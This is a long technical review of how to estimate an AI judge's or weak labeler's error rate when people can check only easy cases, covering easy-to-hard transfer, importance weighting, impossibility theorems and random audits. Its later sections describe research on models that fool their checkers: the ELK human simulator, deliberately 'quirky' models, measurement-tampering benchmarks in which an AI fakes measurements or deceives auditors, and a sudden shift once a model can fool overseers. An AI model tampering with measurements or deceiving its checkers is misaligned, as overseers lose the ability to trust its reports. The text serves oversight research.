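Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of a question's difficulty barely correlate with how hard it is for models. Most of the rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3, where 1 means that two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K's arithmetic problems. But the number of steps had a correlation of only −0.08 in MATH, so even one of the better measures wasn't reliable across datasets.

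One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river was in the easiest tenth. Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain much of this. In the hardest group of GSM8K problems, the researchers found five mislabeled questions, less than 4% of the group.

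Reassuringly, a trusted set that people chose because it was easy to check can still include many cases that are hard for the weak labeler. Suppose the weak labeler is a model, and its errors in the running example are unrelated to what people find hard. A trusted set of the 500 cases that reviewers find easiest would then include about 150 that are hard for the weak labeler, and the labeler's error rate on the set would be 17%, the same as in the pool.

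Human ratings of difficulty poorly predict where a weak model makes mistakes. A company that trusted its AI judge on simple questions and sent only the difficult ones to experts would miss many of the judge's mistakes.

But the correlations, though low, are not zero, and most of the human measures are crude. A question's length, or the grade in which schools teach it, may be only weakly related to how hard its answer is to check. Hase and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as questions got harder on every human measure they used. This is compatible with the low correlations, because a weak tendency across thousands of questions can lower average accuracy on the harder ones while leaving many exceptions. So a trusted set of easy cases will probably still make a weak model look too accurate, though perhaps by less than in the running example.

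### Why the experiments disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to how finely researchers divide questions by difficulty. Earlier work usually compared two or three broad groups, so the "hard" questions could be only slightly harder than the "easy" ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues still recovered 57% of the gap between third-grade and college science, which is a large step by human standards.

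The choice of difficulty measure probably matters more. If human and model difficulty barely correlate, a training set of questions that are easy for people will include many that are hard for models, while a set of questions that almost every model answers correctly will include almost none.

The two ways of dividing questions also suit different purposes. Experts can check what is easy for people, so a test of trusted labels should train on questions people find easy and test on ones they find hard. The experiments of Hase and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are therefore closer to the problem. Those of Kordi and colleagues are more relevant when easy cases are selected using another model, for example by keeping only those on which several weak models give the same answer.

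The models also differed in what they could do before training. A base model may know the answer to a college physics question but fail to give it until a few examples, which can be easy ones, show what is wanted. An instruction-tuned model already answers questions, so it has less to gain from easy examples, and further training can damage its existing abilities. On MATH, Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse. They avoided this by training on correct solutions written by language models. Such damage may explain some of the scores below zero-shot, but it doesn't explain why the harm grew with distance from the training difficulty.

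The training method may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on planning problems, such as finding the shortest time to prepare a meal when some steps can run in parallel. They measured complexity by counting the steps and the dependencies between them. After training on 802 simpler problems, the models also improved on more complex ones with three of the four methods, and reinforcement learning worked best. They did not improve on the more complex problems when fine-tuned on final answers without any reasoning.

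That exception may help explain the results of Kordi and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on some benchmarks where the answer is a single letter or word. Qwen transferred better on GSM8K, where the answers include worked solutions. A model can learn the steps in a worked solution and apply them to a longer problem, but a one-letter answer contains no steps to learn. However, the Llama models, which were also trained on GSM8K, showed almost no transfer.

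*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports another success with reinforcement learning, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with fewer turns could also solve some scrambled with more turns, up to five. In both this test and the planning one, the hard problems are longer versions of the easy ones and need the same procedure, but many hard cases in a real pool need something different. When Lin and colleagues trained models on the same planning problems written as code or graphs, the models didn't reliably get better at the versions in ordinary language.

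Easy data isn't always best for reinforcement learning, either. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye in which training on the hardest examples gave the best results. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it. Students improved after training only on grade-school problems or only on extremely hard ones, but they generally did worse than students trained on a mixture. The problems came from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

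Contamination could affect the results on both sides. If a base model has memorized the answers to hard test questions, training on a few easy examples may be enough to make it produce them, which would look like successful transfer. If an instruction-tuned model has memorized them, its zero-shot score will already be high, and training will seem to add little. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data. A clearer test would be to train a base model and its instruction-tuned version each on questions that are easy for people and on questions that are easy for models, then evaluate them on hard questions written after both models were finished.

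### Learning hard patterns from weak labels

These experiments used correct labels for the easy cases. A strong model can also learn about hard cases from weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes an explanation based on cases that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one.

Suppose a weak model can tell that a customer review is negative if it contains a word such as "terrible", but can't recognize sarcasm. It correctly labels sarcastic reviews that also contain such a word, so a strong model trained on its labels can learn that sarcasm goes with "negative". The strong model can then recognize sarcastic negative reviews that contain no such word, even though the weak model's labels on those reviews are too unreliable to learn from directly.

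*Overlap density* is the share of cases that contain both patterns. It limits how much the strong model can learn, however large the pool is. If 7,000 reviews in a pool of 10,000 have an obvious word and only 70 of those are also sarcastic, the strong model has to learn about sarcasm from those 70.

Shin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the strong model's error rate on cases with only the hard pattern:

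error ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − a − r)

Here ε is the weak model's error rate on these cases, and d is the share of them on which the two models disagree. Among the overlapping cases that the weak model labeled correctly, a is the share on which the strong model disagrees with it, and r is the share on which the strong model's answer changes too easily between similar cases. The term c measures how closely the mislabeled hard cases resemble those overlapping ones.

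Suppose ε and d are both 45%, and a and r are both 5%. If c is 0.8, the strong model's error rate is at most about 25%, well below the weak model's 45%. If c is 0.5, the upper bound rises to about 50%, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The proof also requires the strong model to agree with the weak labels on most overlapping cases.

Real data doesn't come with overlapping cases marked, so the researchers estimated which cases overlapped. They treated cases on which the weak model had low confidence as having only the hard pattern. Among the rest, they counted those that resembled the hard cases as overlapping. They then used 19 datasets to build training sets with different shares of overlapping cases, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak model and Llama 3 8B as the strong one. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the strong model's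 hidden states.

The strong model's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping cases. When there were few of them, or the method for finding them was inaccurate, the strong model could do worse than its weak teacher. With enough of them, it came close to the accuracy it would have reached with true labels. Part of the improvement might have come from cleaner labels, because the cases that the overlapping ones replaced probably included many where the weak teacher was guessing. In a simulation, the researchers avoided this by keeping 100 easy and 100 hard cases and adding overlapping ones. The strong model's accuracy again improved, mostly on cases with only the hard pattern.

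The same idea may apply to a trusted set, though these experiments didn't test it. A case can be easy to check and still contain a hard pattern. For example, a long equation may be hard to solve but easy to check by substituting the answer. Gold labels on such cases could teach a model something about harder ones that nobody can check. A trusted set of cases that are simple in every respect would teach it much less, even if every label was correct. This might also explain why training on what people find easy worked better than training on what models find easy, since a question that almost every model answers correctly is unlikely to contain a pattern that models find hard.

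## What can be known about cases no human can check?

When nobody can check the hard cases, the trusted set contains only easy ones. In the running example, the user has gold labels for 500 easy cases, and the weak labels are wrong on 25 of them, or 5%. Easy cases make up 70% of the pool, so they add 0.70 × 5% = 3.5 percentage points to the pool's error rate. Hard cases add 0.30 × h, where h is the weak labeler's error rate on them. Since h could be anything from 0% to 100%, the pool's error rate could be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%. This is another worst-case bound, and a short proof shows that no method can narrow it without a further assumption.

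### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the labels are yes or no. Two very different situations would produce exactly the data that the user has:

| | Weak labeler right on every hard case | Weak labeler wrong on every hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all 10,000 cases | Same | Same |
| Weak labels of all 10,000 cases | Same | Same |
| Gold labels of the 500 easy cases | Same | Same |
| True labels of the hard cases | Equal to the weak labels | Opposite to the weak labels |
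| Error rate in the pool | 3.5% | 33.5% |

Any method computes its estimate from the observed data, so it gives the same estimate in both worlds. The true error rates are 30 points apart, so the estimate is off by at least 15 points in one of them. In statistical terms, the pool's error rate is not *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions don't determine it, however much data the user collects.

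Gold labels for all 7,000 easy cases would settle the 3.5 points exactly but leave the other 30 unresolved. A second weak labeler would help only a little. If two labelers disagree on 40% of the hard cases, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so their error rates on hard cases add up to at least 40%. But either one could still be right on every hard case.

The argument doesn't depend on extreme error rates, such as the labeler being wrong on every hard case, which is unlikely if it errs on 5% of easy ones. Error rates of 20% and 60% on hard cases fit the data equally well, and they imply pool error rates of 9.5% and 21.5%, respectively. Judging one more plausible than the other requires knowledge from outside the data.

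### When the weight has a zero denominator

Importance weighting fails here without warning. The weight of a hard case would be 0.30/0, which is undefined, but the software never computes it because the trusted set has no hard cases. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.70/1.00 = 0.7, so the weighted error rate is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%, as if the weak labeler made no mistakes on hard cases. If the software rescales the weights to average 1, the result is 5%, as if the weak labeler's error rate were the same on hard cases as on easy ones. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, but here it is 500 out of 500 because all the weights are equal.

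Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that this kind of underestimate occurs for every classifier when the target distribution's *support* (the set of cases that can occur in it) extends beyond that of the training data. The weighted training loss is then lower than the true loss.

The classifier that minimizes the weighted loss may still turn out well by luck. In one illustration, the target data fill four squares in a two-by-two grid, but the training data come only from the two squares on the left, with red points on top and blue ones below. With the same training data, importance weighting works well if the right-hand squares have the same colors as the left, but does no better than guessing if their colors are swapped.

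Fang and colleagues propose *generalized importance weighting*, which splits the target into two parts:

risk = α × (weighted risk inside the training support) + (1 − α) × (average loss outside it)

Here α is the share of the target that lies inside the training support. The method needs a small labeled sample from the whole target. It briefly trains a network on the training data, then fits a boundary around the network's features for those examples. This boundary determines whether each case in the labeled sample counts as inside or outside. The method uses ordinary importance weighting for the inside part and adds the outside cases, with their own labels, to the training.

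One test involved telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. The training set contained only the digits 0 to 3, while the test set contained all ten. The method generally outperformed other weighting methods with only two labeled images of each digit, which meant 12 images for the six digits missing from the training set.

The paper's title calls the method a universal solver, but estimating the last term of its formula requires labels from outside the training support. In the running example, the formula gives 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 45% = 17%, and the 45% must come from hard cases with gold labels. If experts could label even 50 random hard cases, the 30-point range would shrink to a 95% interval about 9 points wide.

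### Impossibility results

*Domain adaptation* means learning from labeled data in one distribution to make predictions in another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study the case where the learner has only unlabeled examples from the target. They examine three assumptions:

- The two sets differ only by covariate shift.
- The inputs themselves have similar distributions.
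- Some rule among those the learner considers has a low error rate on both sets.

They prove that if only covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions hold, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without labeled examples from the target.

One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The labeled set contains only the odd-numbered points, which are all "no", and the target contains only the even-numbered ones, which are all "yes". Covariate shift holds because each point's label is fixed. The inputs are also similar, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set. Suppose the learner considers only rules that assign "yes" up to some threshold and "no" after it. The rule that best fits the labeled points assigns "no" almost everywhere and is wrong on almost the whole target.

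These two sets share no points, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point a tiny probability wouldn't change the outcome. So overlap that exists only in theory is of little use. If a hard case has a one-in-a-million chance of being checked, a trusted set of 500 will almost certainly contain none.

When the trusted set contains only easy cases, its inputs don't resemble the hard ones, and the user has to hope that covariate shift and a good shared rule are enough. A large model can probably represent a rule that is right on both easy and hard cases, but the theorem shows that this doesn't guarantee that any algorithm will find it. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) adds much stronger assumptions, including a rule that makes no errors on the target, yet the amount of data required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs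 grows. In some settings, most of this data can be unlabeled target cases, which are easy to collect.

Training a network to compute features that have the same distribution in both sets does not guarantee that the problem is avoided. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which this training meets its objective perfectly while the error on the target set is arbitrarily large. Suppose half of the easy cases and half of the hard ones are truly "yes". A network could give the hard "yes" cases the same features as the easy "no" cases, and the hard "no" cases the same features as the easy "yes" cases. A classifier using these features could then be right on every easy case and wrong on every hard one, even though the features have the same distribution in both sets.

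These theorems are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the fact that models trained on easy questions have often done well on hard ones. They show that such successes depend on something about the models and the questions that the three assumptions leave out.

### What is true and what a checker would say

AI safety researchers worry about one way a model could be right on easy cases and wrong on hard ones. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that the scene looks good whatever really happens. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract it.

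Suppose people train a second model, the *reporter*, to answer questions about the scene, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They label only scenes that they fully understand. At least two rules fit all of those labels:

| Scene | What is true | What a human checker would say |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: nothing happens | Safe | Safe |
| Easy: a thief takes the diamond on camera | Stolen | Stolen |
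| Hard: a thief takes it and fakes the video | Stolen | Safe |

A reporter that follows the middle column is a *direct translator*, and one that follows the last column is a *human simulator*. They have the same loss on every easy scene, so adding more easy labels can't distinguish them. Labels on hard scenes would favor the human simulator if the checkers were fooled, because it would fit those labels better than the direct translator would.

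The rule the reporter learns depends on which is easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed solution was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers vary without reporting what happened.

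To predict performance on hard cases, a user has to assume some link between those cases and ones people can check. For example, the user might assume that the model represents truth in the same way for both, or that its error rate changes smoothly with difficulty. Later events might reveal the right answers, or people might be able to split hard cases into parts they can check.

### Quirky language models

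A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. If the model represents truth the same way in easy and hard cases, a probe trained on easy cases might also work on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using language models they had trained to make mistakes.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes models of up to 12 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models learned to call a sum correct in "Bob" prompts if its first digit was one too high.

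The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a user who can check only easy cases and then has to judge hard ones on which the model's output is wrong. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the baseline, a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling of 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between baseline and ceiling, compared with 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

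Performance differed a lot between subjects. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on the science questions in SciQ. Performance also depended on the layer, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

Adding unlabeled hard cases made the results worse. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions and 15% when fitted to all the examples.

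Mallen and colleagues also used the hidden states to detect anomalies. They recorded what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged hard questions whose outputs deviated from this pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. A user could rely on these flags to decide when not to trust the model, though they don't give the right answer.

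These results are good evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give. But during fine-tuning, the models learned from correct answers to Alice's questions, apparently including the hard ones, and nobody could provide such answers for questions that people can't check. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, while predicting what a human expert would believe could be nearly as complex as predicting the truth.

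### Measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) give a model several imperfect measurements of whether something good happened. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted set, they may all be positive even when the outcome is bad. The task is to tell these fake positives from real ones without true labels for the untrusted set. Overlap fails by design because the trusted set contains no fake positives.

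One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector change the contents of a virtual vault. Three measurements check whether the contents are shiny, whether they are hard, and whether their printed description includes a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock after the protector has overwritten the other two checks. The dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives.

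Four techniques beat the simple baselines on this dataset. According to the paper's text, none of them came close to a model trained on true labels, but its summary table lists all four as coming close.

The results were worse on a dataset of stories written by GPT-4, in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditors instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories had an AUC well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. On a dataset of ordinary programming problems, the trusted set contained functions of at most four lines, and no technique performed nearly as well as a model trained on true labels. The models could barely predict the test results on this dataset, so it may have been too hard to show much about the techniques.

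The technique that worked best on the stories trained a probe to recognize cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one measurement, so these cases provide information about tampering without gold labels. But if an AI system always fooled every measurement at once, there would be no such cases to learn from.

### Features that stand out more than truth

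A probe may find a feature other than truth if that feature is more prominent in the model's hidden states. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this and two other problems they expect in real use in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They compared probes trained on a labeled easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, with unsupervised methods that use only unlabeled examples of the hard task. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which are not trained as chatbots.

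To test prominent features, they paired correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems and modified one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt said that a character agreed with the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The large effect of agreement is worrying because a character's belief is close to what a human checker would say.

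The researchers asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct. Almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many unsupervised probes.

Another experiment used unbalanced data, in which nearly all the sequences of computer commands were safe. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75 at detecting malicious sequences. The probe trained on the easy task doesn't use those examples, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It had an AUC of 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Labels from an unrelated easy task can therefore be more useful than unlabeled examples of the real one, at least with a capable enough model.

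Finally, the researchers mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and unsure about the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the arithmetic, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method scored below 60%, although some had an AUC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. A user couldn't rely on low confidence to identify the questions the model can't answer.

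Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods, or averaging many probes, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic. Still, their results seriously challenge the assumption that a probe fitted to easy cases will find truth. Such a probe may find truth in one dataset and political leaning in another, and without hard labels the user can't tell which.

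### Does error change smoothly with difficulty?

If the weak labeler's error rate changes gradually with difficulty, a user can extrapolate from the cases people can check. Suppose the running example has ten levels of difficulty with 1,000 cases each, and people can check levels 1 to 7. The error rate rises by one percentage point per level, from 2% at level 1 to 8% at level 7, and averages 5%. Extending the line gives 9%, 10% and 11% for the three hard levels, and an error rate of 6.5% for the whole pool, compared with a true rate of 17%.

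A more cautious user could assume only that the error rate rises by no more than some limit from one level to the next. With a limit of 5 points, the pool's error rate would be at most 8.9%. The limit would have to be at least 18.5 points to allow for the true average of 45% on hard cases, and nothing in the first seven levels suggests such a steep rise.

Some evidence points to gradual change. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, for example, transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. But the *Trust Functions* experiment on mathematics shows how extrapolation can fail. With the smallest teacher, a straight line through the accuracy of the selected labels at the three lowest difficulty levels predicts about 56% accuracy at the next level, where only 19% of the selected labels were correct. The filter selected few labels at the higher levels, but chance alone is unlikely to explain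 so large a drop.

A sudden change is also plausible when a model becomes able to fool its checkers. Its apparent and true success rates would match until then and diverge afterward, with no sign of the change in the labels.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some answers that nobody can check today can be checked later. Events show whether a forecast was right, and a faulty program may eventually crash. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list outcomes that can replace human judgment of each answer, including program execution, game results and the acceptance of a formal proof. A proof checker can verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. If outcomes arrived for a random sample of hard cases, they would provide the labels that generalized importance weighting requires.

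Outcomes usually reveal only some errors, which causes the same bias as follow-up in medicine. Suppose 30% of the wrong weak labels on hard cases are discovered within a year. The user sees 405 of the 1,350 errors, and treating the remaining labels as correct would put the error rate on hard cases at 13.5%. The discovered errors safely raise only the lower limit on the pool's error rate, from 3.5% to 7.6%. The upper limit stays at 33.5% because the remaining hard-case labels could all still be wrong.

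An outcome is also a measurement, so a capable system may be able to tamper with it. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Waiting for an outcome works best when the system can't influence it, as with next month's weather, and worst for outcomes like the system's own reported profits.

### Splitting hard cases into checkable parts

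A person who can't check a long program may be able to check each of its functions. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend human judgment like this. In *amplification*, AI assistants help people evaluate answers, and the assistants are trained by people, possibly with AI help. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. Mallen and colleagues describe early experiments with amplification as promising.

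Small mistakes add up when a case has many parts. Suppose a checker is right about 99% of parts, and one wrong check makes the label for the whole case wrong. With 20 parts, about 82% of the labels would be right, and with 100 parts about 37%. Labels that are 82% accurate would still be useful if the checker's mistakes were independent of the weak labeler's. In the running example, the weak labels on hard cases would then appear to be wrong 47% of the time, close to the true 45%. If the checker and the weak labeler tended to make the same mistakes, the error rate would appear lower than it is.

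The method also fails when every part is correct but the parts don't work together. A security flaw, for example, may arise from two functions that are each harmless alone. Researchers can test for such failures by *sandwiching*, in which people without expert knowledge use the method to judge an AI's answers, and experts then grade the results. But that works only for questions the experts can answer. For harder questions, the user again has to extrapolate from cases that people can check and assume that splitting still works.

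## How can a mismatch be detected?

A user can test whether the trusted set matches the weakly labeled pool before relying on a correction. The easiest tests use data the user already has, but the more convincing ones need new gold labels.

### Checks that need no new labels

The classifier that estimates importance weights can also test for a mismatch. The user trains it on equal numbers of trusted and pool cases, then measures its accuracy on cases held back from training. If the two sets contain the same kinds of inputs, it will be right about half the time. In the running example, if difficulty is recorded, the most accurate classifier labels easy cases "trusted" and hard ones "pool", and is right 60% of the time. On 500 held-back cases, chance alone would almost never produce that score. *Failing Loudly* (2018) recommends then looking at the cases that the classifier most confidently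 assigns to the new data, which here is the pool. Those would be hard cases, so the user would learn what the trusted set lacks.

This test detects differences in inputs but not in error rates. On the 1,000 cases that look alike in every recorded feature, the classifier would do no better than chance, even though the weak labeler errs five times as often on the uncheckable half. The test could also flag a harmless difference, such as older dates on the trusted files. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) makes the same criticism of most common tests that compare two samples.

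*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes the classifier as a test for covariate shift but not for label shift. In practice, label shift will often produce a positive result too, because a trusted set with more pneumonia patients also contains more X-rays that look like pneumonia. The user therefore can't tell from a positive result which correction to apply.

Comparing how often each weak label occurs in the two sets can hint at label shift. In the hospital example, 76% of trusted X-rays had a positive weak label, compared with 55% of the pool, because the trusted set contained more true positives. But in the running example, the weak labeler marks 25.4% of trusted cases and 30.2% of pool cases "yes", although the truth is "yes" for 20% of both. The difference comes entirely from its extra mistakes on hard cases. The comparison can also miss a difference in error rates. If half the cases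 in each set were truly "yes" and the labeler flipped both answers equally often, half of its labels would be "yes" at any error rate.

A few very large importance weights, or a low effective sample size, mean that some kind of case is common in the pool but rare in the trusted set. But nearly equal weights can hide a complete lack of overlap, as they did with the all-easy trusted set. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimated weights for transferring corrections from one subject to another. Their classifier typically separated the two subjects perfectly, yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. Equal weights indicate a good match only if the classifier also cannot tell the sets apart.

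An AI judge can also change over time. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labeled cases that the judge rescores at intervals. Since the cases and their labels stay the same, a lasting change in the scores must come from the judge. But if the anchors are all easy, they won't reveal an update that makes the judge worse only on hard cases.

### A random audit of the pool

A much stronger test is to draw a random sample from the pool, have experts label it, and compare the results with the correction's predictions. The *residual* of a case is the actual outcome minus the prediction. If the correction gives every weak label a 9% chance of being wrong, the residual is 0.91 for a wrong label and −0.09 for a right one. Residuals average zero over the pool if the correction has the right error rate. In the running example, 17% of the pool's weak labels are wrong, so the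 residuals average 0.17 − 0.09 = 0.08.

The number of labels needed to detect this is approximately

n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the reported error rate and p₁ the true one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a reported rate of 9%, the formula gives these sizes:

| True error rate | Random labels needed |
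|---|---|
| 11% | about 1,700 |
| 13% | about 450 |
| 17% | about 120 |
| 25% | about 35 |

The 9% is itself an estimate from 500 trusted cases. Allowing for its sampling error raises the 120 to between 150 and 180.

An audit of 120 cases can show that the 9% figure is wrong but can't give a precise replacement, because its 95% interval would run from about 10% to 24%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of randomly sampled labels needed for a standard error of τ as θ(1 − θ)/τ², where θ is the rate to be estimated. A standard error of two percentage points would take about 350 labels here. The paper also gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true rate is, which requires 738 labels to come within five points with 95% probability.

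An AI judge rarely reduces this work. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another on MMLU-Pro questions. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision in only 6 of the 56 pairs. Even this comparison leaves out the labels needed to find enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration.

The audit fails in the same way as the original trusted set if its hardest cases come back unlabeled. Of 120 random cases, about 36 will be hard. If the experts label only the 84 easy ones, the user will see an error rate of about 5% and conclude that the reported 9% was too pessimistic. The user should instead calculate worst-case bounds. With all 36 hard cases missing, the bounds are 3.5% and 33.5%, as before. With only 6 missing, the experts would find about 18 errors, and the bounds would be roughly 15% and 20%. Ignoring sampling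 error, this range rules out 9% whatever the missing labels are.

An average residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel. A correction that gave every weak label a 17% chance of being wrong would pass the audit, even though the true figures are 5% for easy cases and 45% for hard ones. Checking the residuals separately for each group would reveal the errors, but each group would then need enough labels.

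### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this test to decide whether a judge calibrated on one AI system can evaluate another. They call each combination of a model and its instructions a *policy*. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scores every answer, and the more expensive GPT-5 supplies the trusted scores. On answers from a base policy, they fit a function f that converts the judge's score S and the answer's length X into an expected trusted score. The calibration carries over to a new policy if

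average of [Y − f(S, X)] over the new policy's answers = 0

where Y is the trusted score. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new policy and running a *t-test*, which asks whether the average residual is further from zero than chance would explain. If the policy fails, the user should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score.

The lower end of that range is risky. In the running example, an audit with 50 labels would miss the mismatch about half the time, while one with 200 would miss it about 6% of the time.

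The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the base policy. The calibration passed for a second run of the same model, for the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and for the base model with different instructions. It failed for a policy instructed to confuse and mislead users. The calibrated judge overrated that policy's answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this test couldn't reveal biases that GPT-5 shares with the judge, since both are language models from the same company and received the same scoring instructions.

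A second experiment used short programming problems, where unit tests provide objective labels. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and GPT-4o with standard instructions was the base policy:

| New policy | Programs that passed | Average residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert instructions | 87.2% | Not significant | Pass |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 87.4% | Not significant | Pass |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Fail |
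| Deliberately faulty code | 56.0% | −0.280 | Fail |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure on GPT-4o mini to a judge favoring its own work, but a simpler explanation is that the calibrated judge could barely tell working programs from faulty ones. The base policy's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's passed 80.9%. That 6.5-point difference equals the residual, so the judge gave both policies about the same average score. It also expected about 84% of the deliberately faulty programs to pass. A judge can pass the transport test without being informative, because the test checks only whether its average score is right. The two policies that passed had almost the same success rate as the base policy, so a judge that gave every program the same score would have passed too.

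Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, with the misclassification correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They used 9,999 pairs of answers, and people had preferred the first answer in about half of them. When the calibration and test sets had the same mix, Causal Judge Evaluation had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the misclassification correction. They then changed the share of calibration pairs in which the first answer won. Causal Judge Evaluation's estimate was 14 points too low when the share was 30% and 14 points too high when it was 70%. The average bias of the misclassification correction stayed below 0.7 points.

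Label shift biased Causal Judge Evaluation's estimates because the method learns how likely each true answer is for a given score, and label shift changes that probability. A random audit of the test set would have exposed the bias, which equals the average residual.

### Why a gap in accuracy is a weak signal

A user with some labels from a new setting might compare the share of correct answers there with the share in the trusted set. Afrin and Shihab tested in September 2026 whether the difference, or *accuracy gap*, predicts how well a correction will transfer. Thirteen AI judges gave each answer a probability of being correct, in eight domains including mathematics, programming and summarization. The researchers fitted corrections to these probabilities in one domain and applied them in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, domains and source of answers.

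For the eight main judges, the gap correlated at 0.25 with the change in error after a standard correction (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). When a second model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. The judge's error on 16 labeled cases from the new domain more reliably predicted the size of the error after correction. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy, but a dependable warning sign should still have shown a stronger correlation.

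An example from the paper shows why the gap isn't enough. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance, and these figures are accurate in the original domain. They remain accurate in one new domain but are reversed in another, where 75% of the low-rated answers and only 25% of the high-rated ones are correct. Half of all answers are correct in every domain, so the gap is zero in both new domains, even though the judge's probabilities are off by 50 points in the second.

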